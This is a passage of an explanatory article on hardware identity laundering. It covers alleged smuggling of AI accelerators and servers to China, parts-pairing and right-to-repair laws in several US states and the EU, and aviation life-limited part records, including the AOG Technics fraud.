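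Anyone can detect a card with no processor by plugging it in, so when one goes unnoticed, usually a simple check was skipped. A device key is more useful when the card works but contains a lesser processor. A key in the die is removed along with the processor, so it can't be used to authenticate a replacement. Board serial numbers are also a poor way to count accelerators, because a firm could sell the processors, keep the boards, and still show an auditor the right numbers.

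### Dummy servers and moved labels

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers containing NVIDIA chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege the company had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

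When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of dummies, non-working physical copies of the servers. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The indictment, as quoted in a CNN article on the website of the broadcaster KEYT, alleges that Sun supplied photographs and videos of the dummies to one of the auditors, who was elsewhere being entertained at the buyer's expense. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

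The US Department of Commerce carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that before the inspection, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. The prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether it fooled the Commerce officer.

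Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The case against these two remains unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

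If the allegations are right, the auditors counted stickers. Nobody seems to have switched the servers on and tested the accelerators' device keys, which would have exposed the dummies at once. Inspectors wouldn't have to test every machine either. If a fraction *f* of the servers are dummies and an inspector tests *n* of them at random, the chance of missing the fraud is about:

```
(1 - f)^n
```

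If half of the 2,107 servers had been replaced by dummies, testing ten would miss the fraud about once in a thousand inspections. If only one in twenty had been replaced, the inspector would have to test 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. The inspector has to choose the servers, because an owner could avoid the dummies.

A key test also requires a trustworthy inspector on site. A signature shows that the right chip answered, but not where the chip is, so a reply sent over a network could come from a server in another country. An inspector can avoid this problem by connecting test equipment directly to the machine, but a bribed inspector could skip the test and report that every server passed. The manufacturer could guard against that by sending the random numbers itself and checking the signatures at headquarters, though it would still depend on the inspector to confirm that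 the machines were in the warehouse.

### Four kinds of identity laundering

These cases suggest four ways to disguise a device's identity, and a single fraud may combine several of them. Sun and Xue, for instance, copied serial numbers to make an exchange.

| Type | What is false | Closest case | Legal status | Would testing the device key catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied identity | A fake or inferior device carries a genuine device's number | Dummy servers | One guilty plea, two defendants not convicted | Yes, if somebody switches the device on and tests it directly |
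| Identity left on a shell | The board and label are real, but the processor has gone | Stripped graphics cards | Press reports only | Yes, if the key was in the processor |
| Exchange of a false unit for a true one | The unit handed in | Counterfeit iPhones | Two convictions at trial | Only if the unit should still start |
| False report of scrapping or loss | The statement that a device has failed or gone | May's warranty claims | Guilty plea | No, because nobody presents a device to test |

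Aksoy's relabelled switches also belong under copied identity, since they were real devices posing as better ones.

The evidence is weakest for the last type. May reported false failures, but he didn't have the devices, so he couldn't sell them. An actual owner could do more damage. If firm A reported scrapping 50 accelerators and then sold them to a smuggler, its register would list all 50 as scrapped, and an inspector visiting the firm would have no reason to ask where they were.

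A list of scrapped devices, like a list of stolen TPMs, would help only if whoever next enrolled the accelerators checked it. It would be better to ask for evidence when A makes the report, such as a reading of each chip's scrap state by someone other than A.

### Genuine hardware with false papers

In most of the recent smuggling cases, the smugglers wanted genuine accelerators, so they had no reason to fake them. They lied about what was in the boxes, who was buying the hardware or where it was going.

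*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), sworn by an export-enforcement agent at the Department of Commerce, gives the most detailed account of false labelling. In May 2025 an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey and watched two engineers cover the NVIDIA labels on GPU baseboards (boards that each hold several GPUs) with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. When the agent asked why, one engineer said it was for "export purposes". New labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and listed new serial numbers. Export filings by a shipping company linked to the scheme used similar descriptions and stated that no licence was required.

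The authorities detained equipment worth about $30.3 million. The complaint accuses Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, of helping to organise an attempt to get it back. The Wire China reported that Yuan and another defendant, Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty, while a third, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say the ring exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million.

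The SANDKYAN labels hid a valuable identity during shipping, which is the opposite of laundering. The labels left the device keys untouched, but customs officers work from paperwork and can't easily test a bare baseboard in a sealed box, because someone would first have to install it in a server.

Hardware keys might even have helped the smugglers. The alleged conspirators believed the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million for their return, but insisted on an inspection before paying. Six people came with photographs of the relabelled baseboards and an inventory listing 91 H200 baseboards, and they opened every box. Anyone paying for smuggled accelerators has good reason to check that they are genuine, and a smuggler could use attestation to do this as reliably as an honest buyer could.

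False destinations are even harder to detect from the hardware. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owned a technology company in California, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes allegations of false paperwork and shipments through third countries. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the alleged smuggling to 2023 to 2024. In another case, three people allegedly tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The charges alone do not show that any of the four defendants is guilty.

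Sometimes the buyer is a front. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that Janford Realtor bought GPUs bound for China, though it had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. In a Los Angeles case, the papers for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked valid when the goods left the United States, and prosecutors said that neither destination needed a licence at the time. Forged papers are a known problem with aircraft parts, but a genuine document can also mislead if nobody updates it when the goods are shipped onward.

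The manufacturer's shipping record could expose the smuggled accelerator in the earlier example, but it would not have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the Southeast Asian company was the customer on the manufacturer's books. Anyone who compared a diverted server's device certificate with those books would have found a genuine machine sold to an apparently legitimate buyer. To detect the diversion, they would also have needed to know where the server was or whether the company had resold it.

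Device keys are more useful once investigators have the hardware. Fox's inventory of the detained goods includes 23 NVIDIA baseboards whose part and model the agents couldn't determine because somebody had altered the labels. If the GPUs on those boards had device keys, an examiner could have installed the boards in a server, read the certificates and asked NVIDIA who first bought the hardware.

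## Right-to-repair laws and parts pairing

Most of those frauds deceived people who were reading labels. A machine can instead check its own parts every time it starts. Phone makers do this through parts pairing, in which software lets a part work fully only after the manufacturer has linked it to a particular machine. Pairing can expose a copied or stolen part that a shop assistant would miss. It can also let the manufacturer decide who repairs its products and whether anyone can reuse parts from old ones, and several US states have restricted it for that reason.

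### How a machine checks its parts

A screen, battery or camera may contain a small memory chip with a unique identifier. A typical pairing check works roughly like this:

```
id = identifier read from the part

if id is on the machine's stored list:
    use the part normally
else:
    ask the manufacturer's server about this part and this machine
    if the server approves:
        store id and any settings, use the part normally
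    otherwise:
        flag the part, limit it, or disable it
```

The last line is a policy choice. The machine might only note the replacement in a settings menu, or it might run the part without some features or refuse to use it.

The server's response may include calibration data, which corrects for small differences between individual parts. Calibration is a real technical need, but if only the manufacturer's server can supply the data, withholding it has much the same effect as locking the part.

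Somebody can copy the identifier from a genuine screen into a fake one, just as they can copy a serial number, unless the machine verifies a device key in the part.

### Apple's Repair Assistant

Apple (2024) announced in April that customers and independent repairers would be able to use parts from old iPhones. The tool for this, Repair Assistant, arrived with iOS 18 that autumn. It can also configure parts installed in some earlier repairs. According to MacRumors' *iOS 18 Includes 'Repair Assistant' For Configuring Genuine Apple Replacement Parts* (2024), an owner who had an outside shop fit an Apple battery can configure it as genuine.

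According to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*, the repairer fits the part, updates the phone to the latest software, connects it to Wi-Fi and chooses "Restart & Finish Repair" in the settings. Repair Assistant then installs the calibration data. It handles four kinds of part on an iPhone 12 and six on an iPhone 16. On the iPhone 15 and later, the repairer can take the part from another phone of the same model.

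If nobody finishes the repair, most iPhones keep working, though the new part may perform less well. Face and fingerprint recognition (Face ID and Touch ID) stay off until someone calibrates their parts. The newest models have stricter requirements. On an iPhone 18 Pro, the camera doesn't work until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone. Apple's repair manual for the previous model, *iPhone 17 Pro Camera*, only recommends running Repair Assistant after replacing the camera.

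Repair Assistant also checks for theft. Apple's Activation Lock stops anyone from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone without the owner's account details, so thieves break up locked phones and sell the parts. In response, Apple restricts calibration of a part if the phone under repair detects that it came from a device with Activation Lock or Lost Mode turned on (MacRumors, *Apple to Allow Used Parts for Repairs, Starting With iPhone 15 Lineup*, 2024). A part that nobody can unlock is also ineligible for warranty service, and the owner can't trade in the phone that contains it.

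A phone whose owner forgot to turn off Activation Lock before selling it is locked in the same way as a stolen one. The refurbisher John Bumstead, whose criticism PhoneArena reported, argues that the policy makes every component of a locked phone useless for repairs, and that few unlocked parts are available. A firm that buys a pallet of locked phones is in much the same position as a buyer of accelerators locked to a key the seller has lost. Lost Mode would be a better sign of theft, because an owner has to turn it on after losing the phone, whereas Activation Lock is normally on all the time. But a thief can strip a phone for parts before its owner reports anything.

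Repair Assistant leaves an incomplete repair history in at least one case. Two employees of iFixit, a company that sells repair parts and campaigns for repair laws, each tried the tool on a pair of iPhone 15 models. One of them swapped the logic board, which holds the phone's main processor, and the phone got stuck restarting. According to iFixit, putting the original board back fixed the fault, but the parts history disappeared, leaving no obvious record of the swap. Platform certificates also fail to show when a part has been replaced and the original later put back.

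### Three states that restrict pairing

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) all define parts pairing as a manufacturer's practice of "using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier". That definition is broader than the usual meaning of the term, because it includes software that only lists parts. It would probably also include a server that reads its accelerators' device certificates.

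The three laws therefore don't ban pairing itself. They ban a manufacturer from using it to:

- prevent or hinder an owner or independent repairer from installing or enabling a replacement part that otherwise works, even if the manufacturer hasn't approved the part;
- reduce the equipment's functionality or performance;
- make the equipment display misleading warnings about unidentified parts.

The details differ:

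| | Oregon | Colorado | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Generally for personal or household use | Most hardware that depends on digital electronics, including business equipment | Generally for personal or household use |
| Pairing rules apply to products first made after | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Misleading warnings | Banned if the owner can't dismiss them at once | Banned, "particularly" if the owner can't dismiss them at once | Banned if the owner can't dismiss them at once |
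| Pairing the law expressly allows | Limiting an overheating battery | Recording and displaying repairs; separate biometric parts | Separate biometric parts |
| Examples of exempt products | Vehicles, medical devices, game consoles, anything never sold at retail to consumers | Vehicles, medical devices, game consoles, industrial and energy equipment | Vehicles, medical devices, farm equipment, anything never sold at retail to consumers |

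The biometric exemption covers a standalone fingerprint reader, but not one built into a part that people often replace, such as a screen or keyboard.

Each law also requires manufacturers to supply parts, tools and documentation, and these duties cover older products than the pairing rules do. In Colorado and Washington, they cover products first made and sold since July 2021. In Oregon, they go back to 2015 for most products, according to iFixit.

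The iPhone 18 Pro's camera could become a test case for the pairing rules. Apple presumably first made the phone after January 2026, so all three laws would cover it. A camera that stays off until Apple's server supplies data looks like a working part that pairing has disabled. Apple could reply that the camera doesn't work properly until somebody calibrates it, and that any owner can run Repair Assistant. But Apple only recommends the same step on the iPhone 17 Pro, which weakens that reply.

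None of the three laws has a clear exception for locking stolen parts. Manufacturers don't have to supply tools that would override anti-theft measures set by the equipment's owner, but this exemption doesn't extend to the ban on blocking parts. Apple could argue that a thief isn't an owner, but that argument is weaker against a refurbisher who honestly bought a locked phone and owns it.

### Laws that let manufacturers require approval

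The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2963*, in force since September 2026, and the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2700* (2026) require manufacturers to make parts, tools and documentation available to owners and independent repairers, but neither restricts parts pairing. Both explicitly allow manufacturers to require authorisation or an internet connection before anyone uses a part or tool. A phone maker could follow either law and still refuse to enable a genuine part until its server approved the repair.

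Both laws cover products sold to consumers at a wholesale price of at least $50 and exempt vehicles, medical devices, game consoles and large home appliances, among other things. The Kansas law applies only to equipment that first goes on sale in the state from July 2027. A manufacturer can avoid supplying parts by refunding the original buyer or, under certain conditions, replacing the product.

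Connecticut's law, *Repair of Consumer Goods* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), took effect in July 2026. It covers most new home electronics and appliances, except for some products such as game consoles and alarm systems, according to Waste Dive. CT Mirror reported that manufacturers must supply parts, tools and documentation for three or five years, depending on the product's price.

EU Directive 2024/1799, which applies from 31 July 2026, bars manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, such as protecting intellectual property. This general rule does not define parts pairing, but it specifically protects the use of second-hand and compatible parts that meet legal requirements. It covers a list of product types, including phones, tablets, washing machines, servers and data-storage products. But the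 directive concerns goods that consumers buy, so a server that a firm buys for its data centre appears to fall outside it. A manufacturer that locked parts to deter theft would have to show that this reason justified the lock, and courts in different member states might disagree about whether it did.

### Colorado and data-centre equipment

Colorado is the exception for business hardware. Its law defines a manufacturer as a firm that supplies equipment to "any individual, business, or other entity", and doesn't require the equipment to be for household use. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* concluded in 2024 that the law applies to data-centre servers. None of the listed exemptions covers AI accelerators, although the legislature has since exempted quantum computers and sensors.

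Equipment makers tried to change this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026) would have exempted information technology intended for critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The attorney general could have reviewed whether the equipment was really meant for such use and whether its maker sold it under business or government contracts rather than at retail. The equipment would have counted as exempt during the review. Most data-centre accelerators would easily have passed the test on sales contracts.

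The Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 13 on 16 April, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official history, *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026). Eleven days later, a House committee rejected it by 7 votes to 4 and postponed it indefinitely, which killed it. The committee's record, *Bill Summary For SB26-090* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), lists Cisco and several technology trade associations among the supporters. Repair groups, recyclers and the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, opposed it.

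Supporters of the exemption argued that repair information could help an attacker. Representative Anthony Hartsook, a sponsor who had worked on critical infrastructure at the Pentagon, told the committee that hostile governments could use it to reverse-engineer vital systems, according to the Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails*. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, added that Colorado was the only one of nine states with repair laws to include critical infrastructure. Texas and Kansas expressly exempt it. Oregon and Washington get a similar result by covering household products and excluding those never sold at retail to consumers.

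Opponents answered that critical infrastructure mostly runs on ordinary equipment. Jake Blough, a retired repairman, pointed out that a water department and a bookshop may use the same model of router. A school's technicians could then lose the right to repair a server because a power plant owns the same model. Bone, a consultant in the second-hand equipment trade, described repairing military computers that their manufacturers considered obsolete. Bone, like Cisco, has a commercial interest in the outcome, but a buyer of old accelerators could easily face the same problem once the manufacturer stops supporting them.

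The security argument is stronger for some tools than for others. A wiring diagram doesn't let anybody impersonate a server, but a tool that gives a new TPM a manufacturer's certificate would be more dangerous because a counterfeiter could use it too. In Oregon, Washington and Texas, the definition of a "tool" includes software that pairs a part. The Kansas definition is almost the same as the Texan one, but has "repairs" where Texas has "pairs". If the same rule applied to servers, a manufacturer could comply and still keep its signing key private by running an online service that tested the new part and signed a certificate for any repairer who asked.

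Colorado's law requires makers of farm equipment and powered wheelchairs to supply whatever a repairer needs to reset an electronic security lock that a repair has disabled, but it expressly excludes other digital equipment from this duty. A manufacturer may therefore not have to help if a main board repair leaves an accelerator locked. The pairing rules may also not cover processors locked by fuses to one server maker, because the lock checks the maker's key rather than a unique identifier for the part.

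### Theft, counterfeits and safety against price and waste

Apple opposed Oregon's bill because of its pairing rules. John Perry, a security manager at the company, told senators that the rules would undermine users' security, safety and privacy, according to Salem Reporter's *‘Right to repair’ bill passes Legislature, heads to Gov. Kotek*. Google supported the bill, and Intel, Amazon and Microsoft were neutral, so not all manufacturers regard pairing as essential.

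Manufacturers' best reason to block a part is to deter theft. A buyer who wants a cheap screen and doesn't care where it came from may ignore a warning, but a screen that never works properly is worth less to the thief. MacRumors reported that customers and law enforcement officials had originally asked for Activation Lock. Their requests are evidence that they expected a lock to help, but they don't establish how many thefts it prevents once Apple extends it to parts.

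Counterfeits are a weaker reason to stop a part from running. A buyer who pays for a genuine accelerator and gets an altered one mainly needs to know that, and a clear warning is enough. A warning also leaves owners free to choose a cheaper compatible part. People who bought fake graphics cards with the wrong processor did lose money, but they lost it because nobody told them what they were getting, not because the cards could run.

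Safety risks vary by part. A faulty battery can start a fire, so Oregon's law allows a phone to limit an overheating one, which protects people who never agreed to the risk. That risk doesn't justify rejecting a healthy battery just because an independent shop fitted it. Texas and Kansas let a manufacturer withhold parts for repairs that could threaten someone's life or health, but only if it provides physical evidence of the threat.

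Repairers and legislators argue that repair restrictions make people pay more and throw away repairable equipment. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that consumers with broken electronics often have little choice but to replace them, because repairs need special tools, unique parts and software they can't get. The restrictions hit low-income communities and communities of color hardest, according to KUOW's *WA consumers will gain right to repair cellphones and other electronics*. Oregon's legislature found that repair and reuse reduce waste, emissions and the use of raw materials. These findings concern repair restrictions in general, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from parts pairing or how much prices would fall without it.

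A more specific complaint is that manufacturers control the second-hand market. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation's Strongest* accused Cisco of trying to protect a monopoly on servicing its equipment. A manufacturer that approves used parts has an incentive to make approval difficult if it also sells new machines and repairs old ones. Apple's decision to support used parts suggests that public pressure and new laws can counter that incentive, although Apple still decides which parts qualify.

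### Recording a replacement or refusing to run it

Suppose firm A's server is new enough for Colorado's pairing rules, and an independent workshop replaces accelerator 5. The manufacturer could have designed the server to respond in several ways. The table compares how the laws would treat each design, ignoring for the moment that only Colorado's clearly reaches a data-centre server:

| Server's response | Colorado | Oregon and Washington | Texas and Kansas | EU directive |
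|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the new serial number and displays the change | Expressly allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if it doesn't impede repair |
| Calls a genuine part fake | Banned | Banned if the owner can't dismiss the warning at once | No specific rule | Banned if it impedes repair without good reason |
| Runs the part slowly until the manufacturer approves it | Banned | Banned | Probably allowed | Banned without good reason |
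| Refuses to run the part until the manufacturer approves it | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Banned without good reason |

Colorado's law is therefore the only one of these that expressly permits the record, forbids the refusal and covers the equipment. Oregon and Washington have nearly the same rules for household products, but their laws permit recording only in that they don't ban it. A legislature that wanted trustworthy repair histories for accelerators could start from Colorado's wording.

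Colorado's parts-pairing rules apply to products first made after January 2026, so they may not protect owners of the many older accelerator designs now reaching the second-hand market. Those owners can still ask for parts and manuals if their equipment dates from July 2021 or later.

In the second row, if A's server can't find a signed record for the new accelerator, it could truthfully report "no repair record found". A warning of "counterfeit accelerator" would be misleading if the workshop had fitted a genuine part but not filed a record. The law gives manufacturers a reason to state what the server checked and leave the conclusion to the owner.

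All three states that restrict pairing also require independent repairers to tell the current owner, here A, before a repair whether they use parts from other suppliers. Oregon requires them to hold a recognised certification as well, which could help a buyer decide whose delta certificates to trust. But the disclosure goes only to A, so a firm that later buys the server may never see it.

A manufacturer could use a list of stolen accelerators in the same two ways. Colorado's law doesn't ban an accurate "reported stolen" warning next to a part, though its permission to record and display fits only loosely, since a theft isn't a repair. Disabling the part is riskier, because the accelerator still works and its present owner may have bought it in good faith. A federal law requiring manufacturers to disable diverted accelerators would presumably override Colorado's ban.

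These laws restrict manufacturers but not customers, so a cloud company's client can still refuse to send data to a server with an unrecorded accelerator, and a buyer can refuse to pay for that server. This makes a record useful against stolen and smuggled parts even if the server runs them. But if most buyers insisted on a record that only the manufacturer could sign, independent workshops would lose their customers much as they would under a lock, without the manufacturer breaking Colorado's law. A manufacturer that refuses vouchers to machines with outside repairs could have the same effect. To prevent this, independent repairers would have to be able to add entries to the record, each showing who signed it, and each buyer would have to be free to decide how much weight to give them.

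## Aircraft parts records as a precedent

In commercial aviation, independent repairers add signed entries to a part's history, and each buyer decides whether to accept them. An airline that buys a used turbine disk normally asks for back-to-birth traceability, which means documents accounting for every flight since the disk left the factory. Regulators generally require less, but a disk with a gap in its history is harder to sell.

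### Why a disk needs a history

A turbine disk is the metal wheel that holds the turbine blades in a jet engine. Each flight spins, heats and cools the disk, which gradually weakens the metal. If a disk bursts, fragments can tear through the engine casing, and an engine can't carry a spare disk. The designer therefore sets a limit, usually in flight cycles (one take-off and one landing), after which the disk may no longer fly. IATA, the airlines' trade association, calls components with such limits life-limited parts in its *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020). Most of them are in engines.

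Inspecting the metal doesn't show how many cycles a disk has been through. Of two disks that look identical, one may have 500 cycles left and the other 15,000, and only the records show which is which.

That record starts with a birth document, in which the manufacturer gives the disk's part and serial numbers and confirms that it has never run. Every later installation, removal or change of airline adds an entry with the date, the aircraft, the engine and the running totals. Entries also give the engine's thrust rating, because the same disk may have a lower limit in an engine set to a higher thrust. Even a delivery flight between two storage sites counts. IATA proposed putting all this in one standard spreadsheet per part, or in an online file that each owner could add to but nobody could delete from.

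### One disk, three engines

Suppose an engine disk is allowed 20,000 cycles at a lower thrust or 15,000 at a higher one. Airline P receives it in a new engine, moves it to a second engine during a repair, and later sells it to a parts trader. Airline Q buys the disk and fits it to a third engine.

| Airline | Engine | Thrust | Cycles flown | Limit at that thrust | Share of life used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
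| P | 1 | Lower | 6,000 | 20,000 | 30% |
| P | 2 | Higher | 3,000 | 15,000 | 20% |
| Q | 3 | Lower | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20% |

Engine makers have their own formulas for combining these figures. A simple one adds the shares:

```
life used   = 30% + 20% + 20% = 70%
cycles left = 30% of 20,000 = 6,000 at the lower thrust
           or 30% of 15,000 = 4,500 at the higher thrust
```

Q might instead have the total of 13,000 cycles but not the thrust ratings. If Q assumes the disk always flew at the lower thrust, it will expect 7,000 more cycles, which is 1,000 too many. The safe assumption is that the disk always flew at the higher thrust, but that leaves only about 2,700 cycles at the lower thrust. Q would then lose more than half of the disk's remaining life because of a missing document.

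If all of P's records for engine 2 have disappeared, Q may not be able to justify any total. According to IATA, European rules require an operator to replace a part that lacks satisfactory evidence of the life it has used. The disk might be sound, but it would be worth little more than its metal.

Traders usually try to find the papers first. In *Bringing LLP “Back to Birth” Documentation to the 21st Century and Beyond*, Weinberg calls this a "treasure hunt" and says it takes staff time and lowers the part's price. If an airline has collapsed, IATA's guide allows the leasing company to hire an engineering firm to certify the records in the airline's place, with a letter explaining why. If a record contains an error that its author can't or won't correct, the current holder may sign a written explanation and attach the evidence. Owners of second-hand accelerators could use both procedures,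 since they too may depend on signatures from firms that no longer exist.

### Who signs what

The two best-known forms are Form 8130-3, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Form 1, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both are authorised release certificates, which state that a part is new or that an approved organisation has worked on it and released it for service. They are only part of a disk's file:

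| Document | What it states | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Birth document | The part is new, with zero cycles | Manufacturer |
| FAA Form 8130-3 or EASA Form 1 | The part is fit for service, and what work it has had | Manufacturer or approved repair organisation |
| Status sheet | Cycles flown at each thrust, the limit and the cycles left | Airline; the repair shop after a shop visit |
| Operational history | Every installation and removal at one airline | Airline |
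| Incident/accident clearance statement | Whether the aircraft or engine was in an incident | Airline or owner |
| ATA Spec 106 form | Where the seller got the part, and its condition | Seller |

The last two documents carry less legal weight. The ATA form, from a US airline trade association, is a seller's own statement and doesn't establish that a part is fit to fly. No regulator requires the incident statement, and IATA's guide, which helped standardise it, says it adds nothing to the part's safety. Buyers ask for it because a disk that has been through a crash is hard to sell, even after a repair shop has approved it.

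### What the law requires

US law requires a record of a part's current status but not its full history. Section 121.380 of the federal aviation rules (*Maintenance recording requirements*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires airlines to record the current status of every life-limited part. Section 91.417 applies the same rule to aircraft owners and operators generally. *Maintenance records* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, requires the seller of an aircraft to hand over this record with it. Owners may discard records of ordinary maintenance after a year, or sooner if later work supersedes them.

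In 2009 a lawyer for Phoenix Heliparts, a repair firm, complained that the FAA's office in Scottsdale, Arizona, was demanding back-to-birth records, which trace a part's use back to the factory. The FAA's legal department replied in *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009) that the regulations don't require them. An operator has to show the time used "with a sufficient degree of certainty", and needs records back to the factory only if its other records are too incomplete to establish the total. The letter repeated a 1992 interpretation, and a draft circular on maintenance records posted online by ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations, still cites it.

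European rules don't use the term "back to birth" either, according to EASA's *Is there any European requirement to maintain the back-to-birth traceability*, but they require more than the American ones. Owners must keep an in-service history of each life-limited part, showing when it was installed and removed. IATA points out that this history can amount to a full set of earlier installation records if a disk's limit depends on the engines it has been in.

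Buyers and leasing companies want the full history under either system. A status sheet gives only a total, which the buyer can't check without the entries behind it. The buyer also expects to resell the part to somebody who will ask for the same papers. Leasing companies own more than half of the world's airliners, according to IATA's *Aviation Supply Chain*, so their return conditions affect most airlines. A part without that history can therefore be legal to fly but "commercially impaired", as a working group of parts suppliers and aircraft recyclers puts it in ASA/AFRA's *Navigating Documentation Challenges in Aviation Technical Records*.

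IATA complains in its guide that these demands keep growing, often for no obvious reason. Once one buyer asks for a new document, others become reluctant to accept a part without it. IATA represents airlines, which have to produce the paperwork, so it has an interest in reducing it. But it is right that nobody can later create a document that an earlier owner never made. Its template required the new documents only for events after 2020, so that older parts wouldn't suddenly lose their value. Any new record for accelerators would need a similar starting date, or it would penalise every machine already in use.

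### Retired and rebuilt parts

A worn-out disk can look good enough to sell. Congress ordered the FAA to write a rule on how to dispose of such parts, and the rule became section 43.10. When it proposed the rule, the FAA (2000) reported that accident investigators and routine inspections had found parts past their life limits installed on aircraft.

Whoever removes a life-limited part must now control it in a way that deters anyone from using it past its limit. This applies to unlicensed scrap dealers as well as repair shops. The methods listed in eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* include:

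- keeping a record of the part number, serial number and life used;
- attaching a tag with the same information;
- marking the life used on the part itself, either permanently or not;
- storing the part away from usable stock, with a record;
- mutilating it so thoroughly that nobody could rework it to look airworthy.

A firm that sells the part must pass on the tag, mark or record, unless it has mutilated the part first. US law doesn't require firms to destroy expired parts, so an expired disk may lawfully sit on a shelf with a paper tag, which a thief can remove. The law behind the rule also excluded parts removed before it took effect, according to the FAA's *Safe Disposition of Life-Limited Aircraft Parts* (2002). In Europe, repair organisations must permanently keep expired parts out of the supply system. The recyclers' association AFRA has added voluntary standards for dismantling aircraft,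 in force since January 2026, and a standard end-of-life certificate, described in its *Best Management Practice*.

Refurbishers of accelerators might prefer a different precedent. Under eCFR's *Rebuilt engine maintenance records*, an owner may start a new record, without previous operating history, for an engine that its manufacturer has rebuilt. This makes some sense for wear, because rebuilding corrects much of it, but it would be a poor rule for diverted hardware. A smuggled accelerator that went through an authorised refurbisher would get a new record without the entries an investigator needed.

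### AOG Technics

The worst recent failure of aircraft parts records involved AOG Technics, a small British parts trader whose director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, worked from a home office in Surrey. Between January 2019 and July 2023, the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates for £6.9 million, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used airliner engine.

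Zamora altered genuine certificates on a home computer. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* reports that the certificates falsely described parts as new or overhauled. Zamora also forged shipping documents to suggest that the parts came straight from manufacturers such as Safran, and invented sales and quality managers whose names appeared on emails and paperwork.

These figures average about £115 per part, so most of what AOG sold can't have been turbine disks. Small parts often have no serial number. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Back-to-Birth Traceability is STILL NOT a Legal Requirement* explains that buyers don't normally ask for a full history of such parts, partly because nobody could prove that the documents belonged to a particular part. Zamora mostly had to forge one certificate at a time, not a chain of records from several airlines, so the case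 is poor evidence about how well back-to-birth records resist fraud.

In June 2023 TAP Air Portugal noticed that a part didn't seem to match its paperwork. The airline asked Safran, which recognised the certificate as fake. Regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union then issued alerts covering everything AOG had sold. Aviation Week's *How To Eliminate Unapproved Parts In Aviation* gives an early count of 95 parts with false documents, affecting more than a hundred engines. The 95 are presumably types or batches of parts, since more engines than that were affected. The Serious Fraud Office doesn't state how many aircraft were grounded, but it puts the losses of airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million, nearly six times what the parts had sold for.

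Zamora pleaded guilty on 1 December 2025 to fraudulent trading, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Director Pleads Guilty to Fraud Over Fake Plane Parts Sales* (2025). A London court sentenced him to four years and eight months on 23 February 2026. The judge called the fraud a "more or less complete undermining" of the rules that protect passengers, Airline Routes & Ground Services reported.

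A customer exposed the fraud with a single enquiry to the supposed issuer, but only after more than four years. Industry habits probably contributed to the delay. IATA's 2020 guide had advised that recipients of technical records shouldn't need to verify who signed them, because regulators approve and audit the record systems of airlines and repair shops. That reasoning fails if a document didn't come from the firm named on it.

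### What the industry changed

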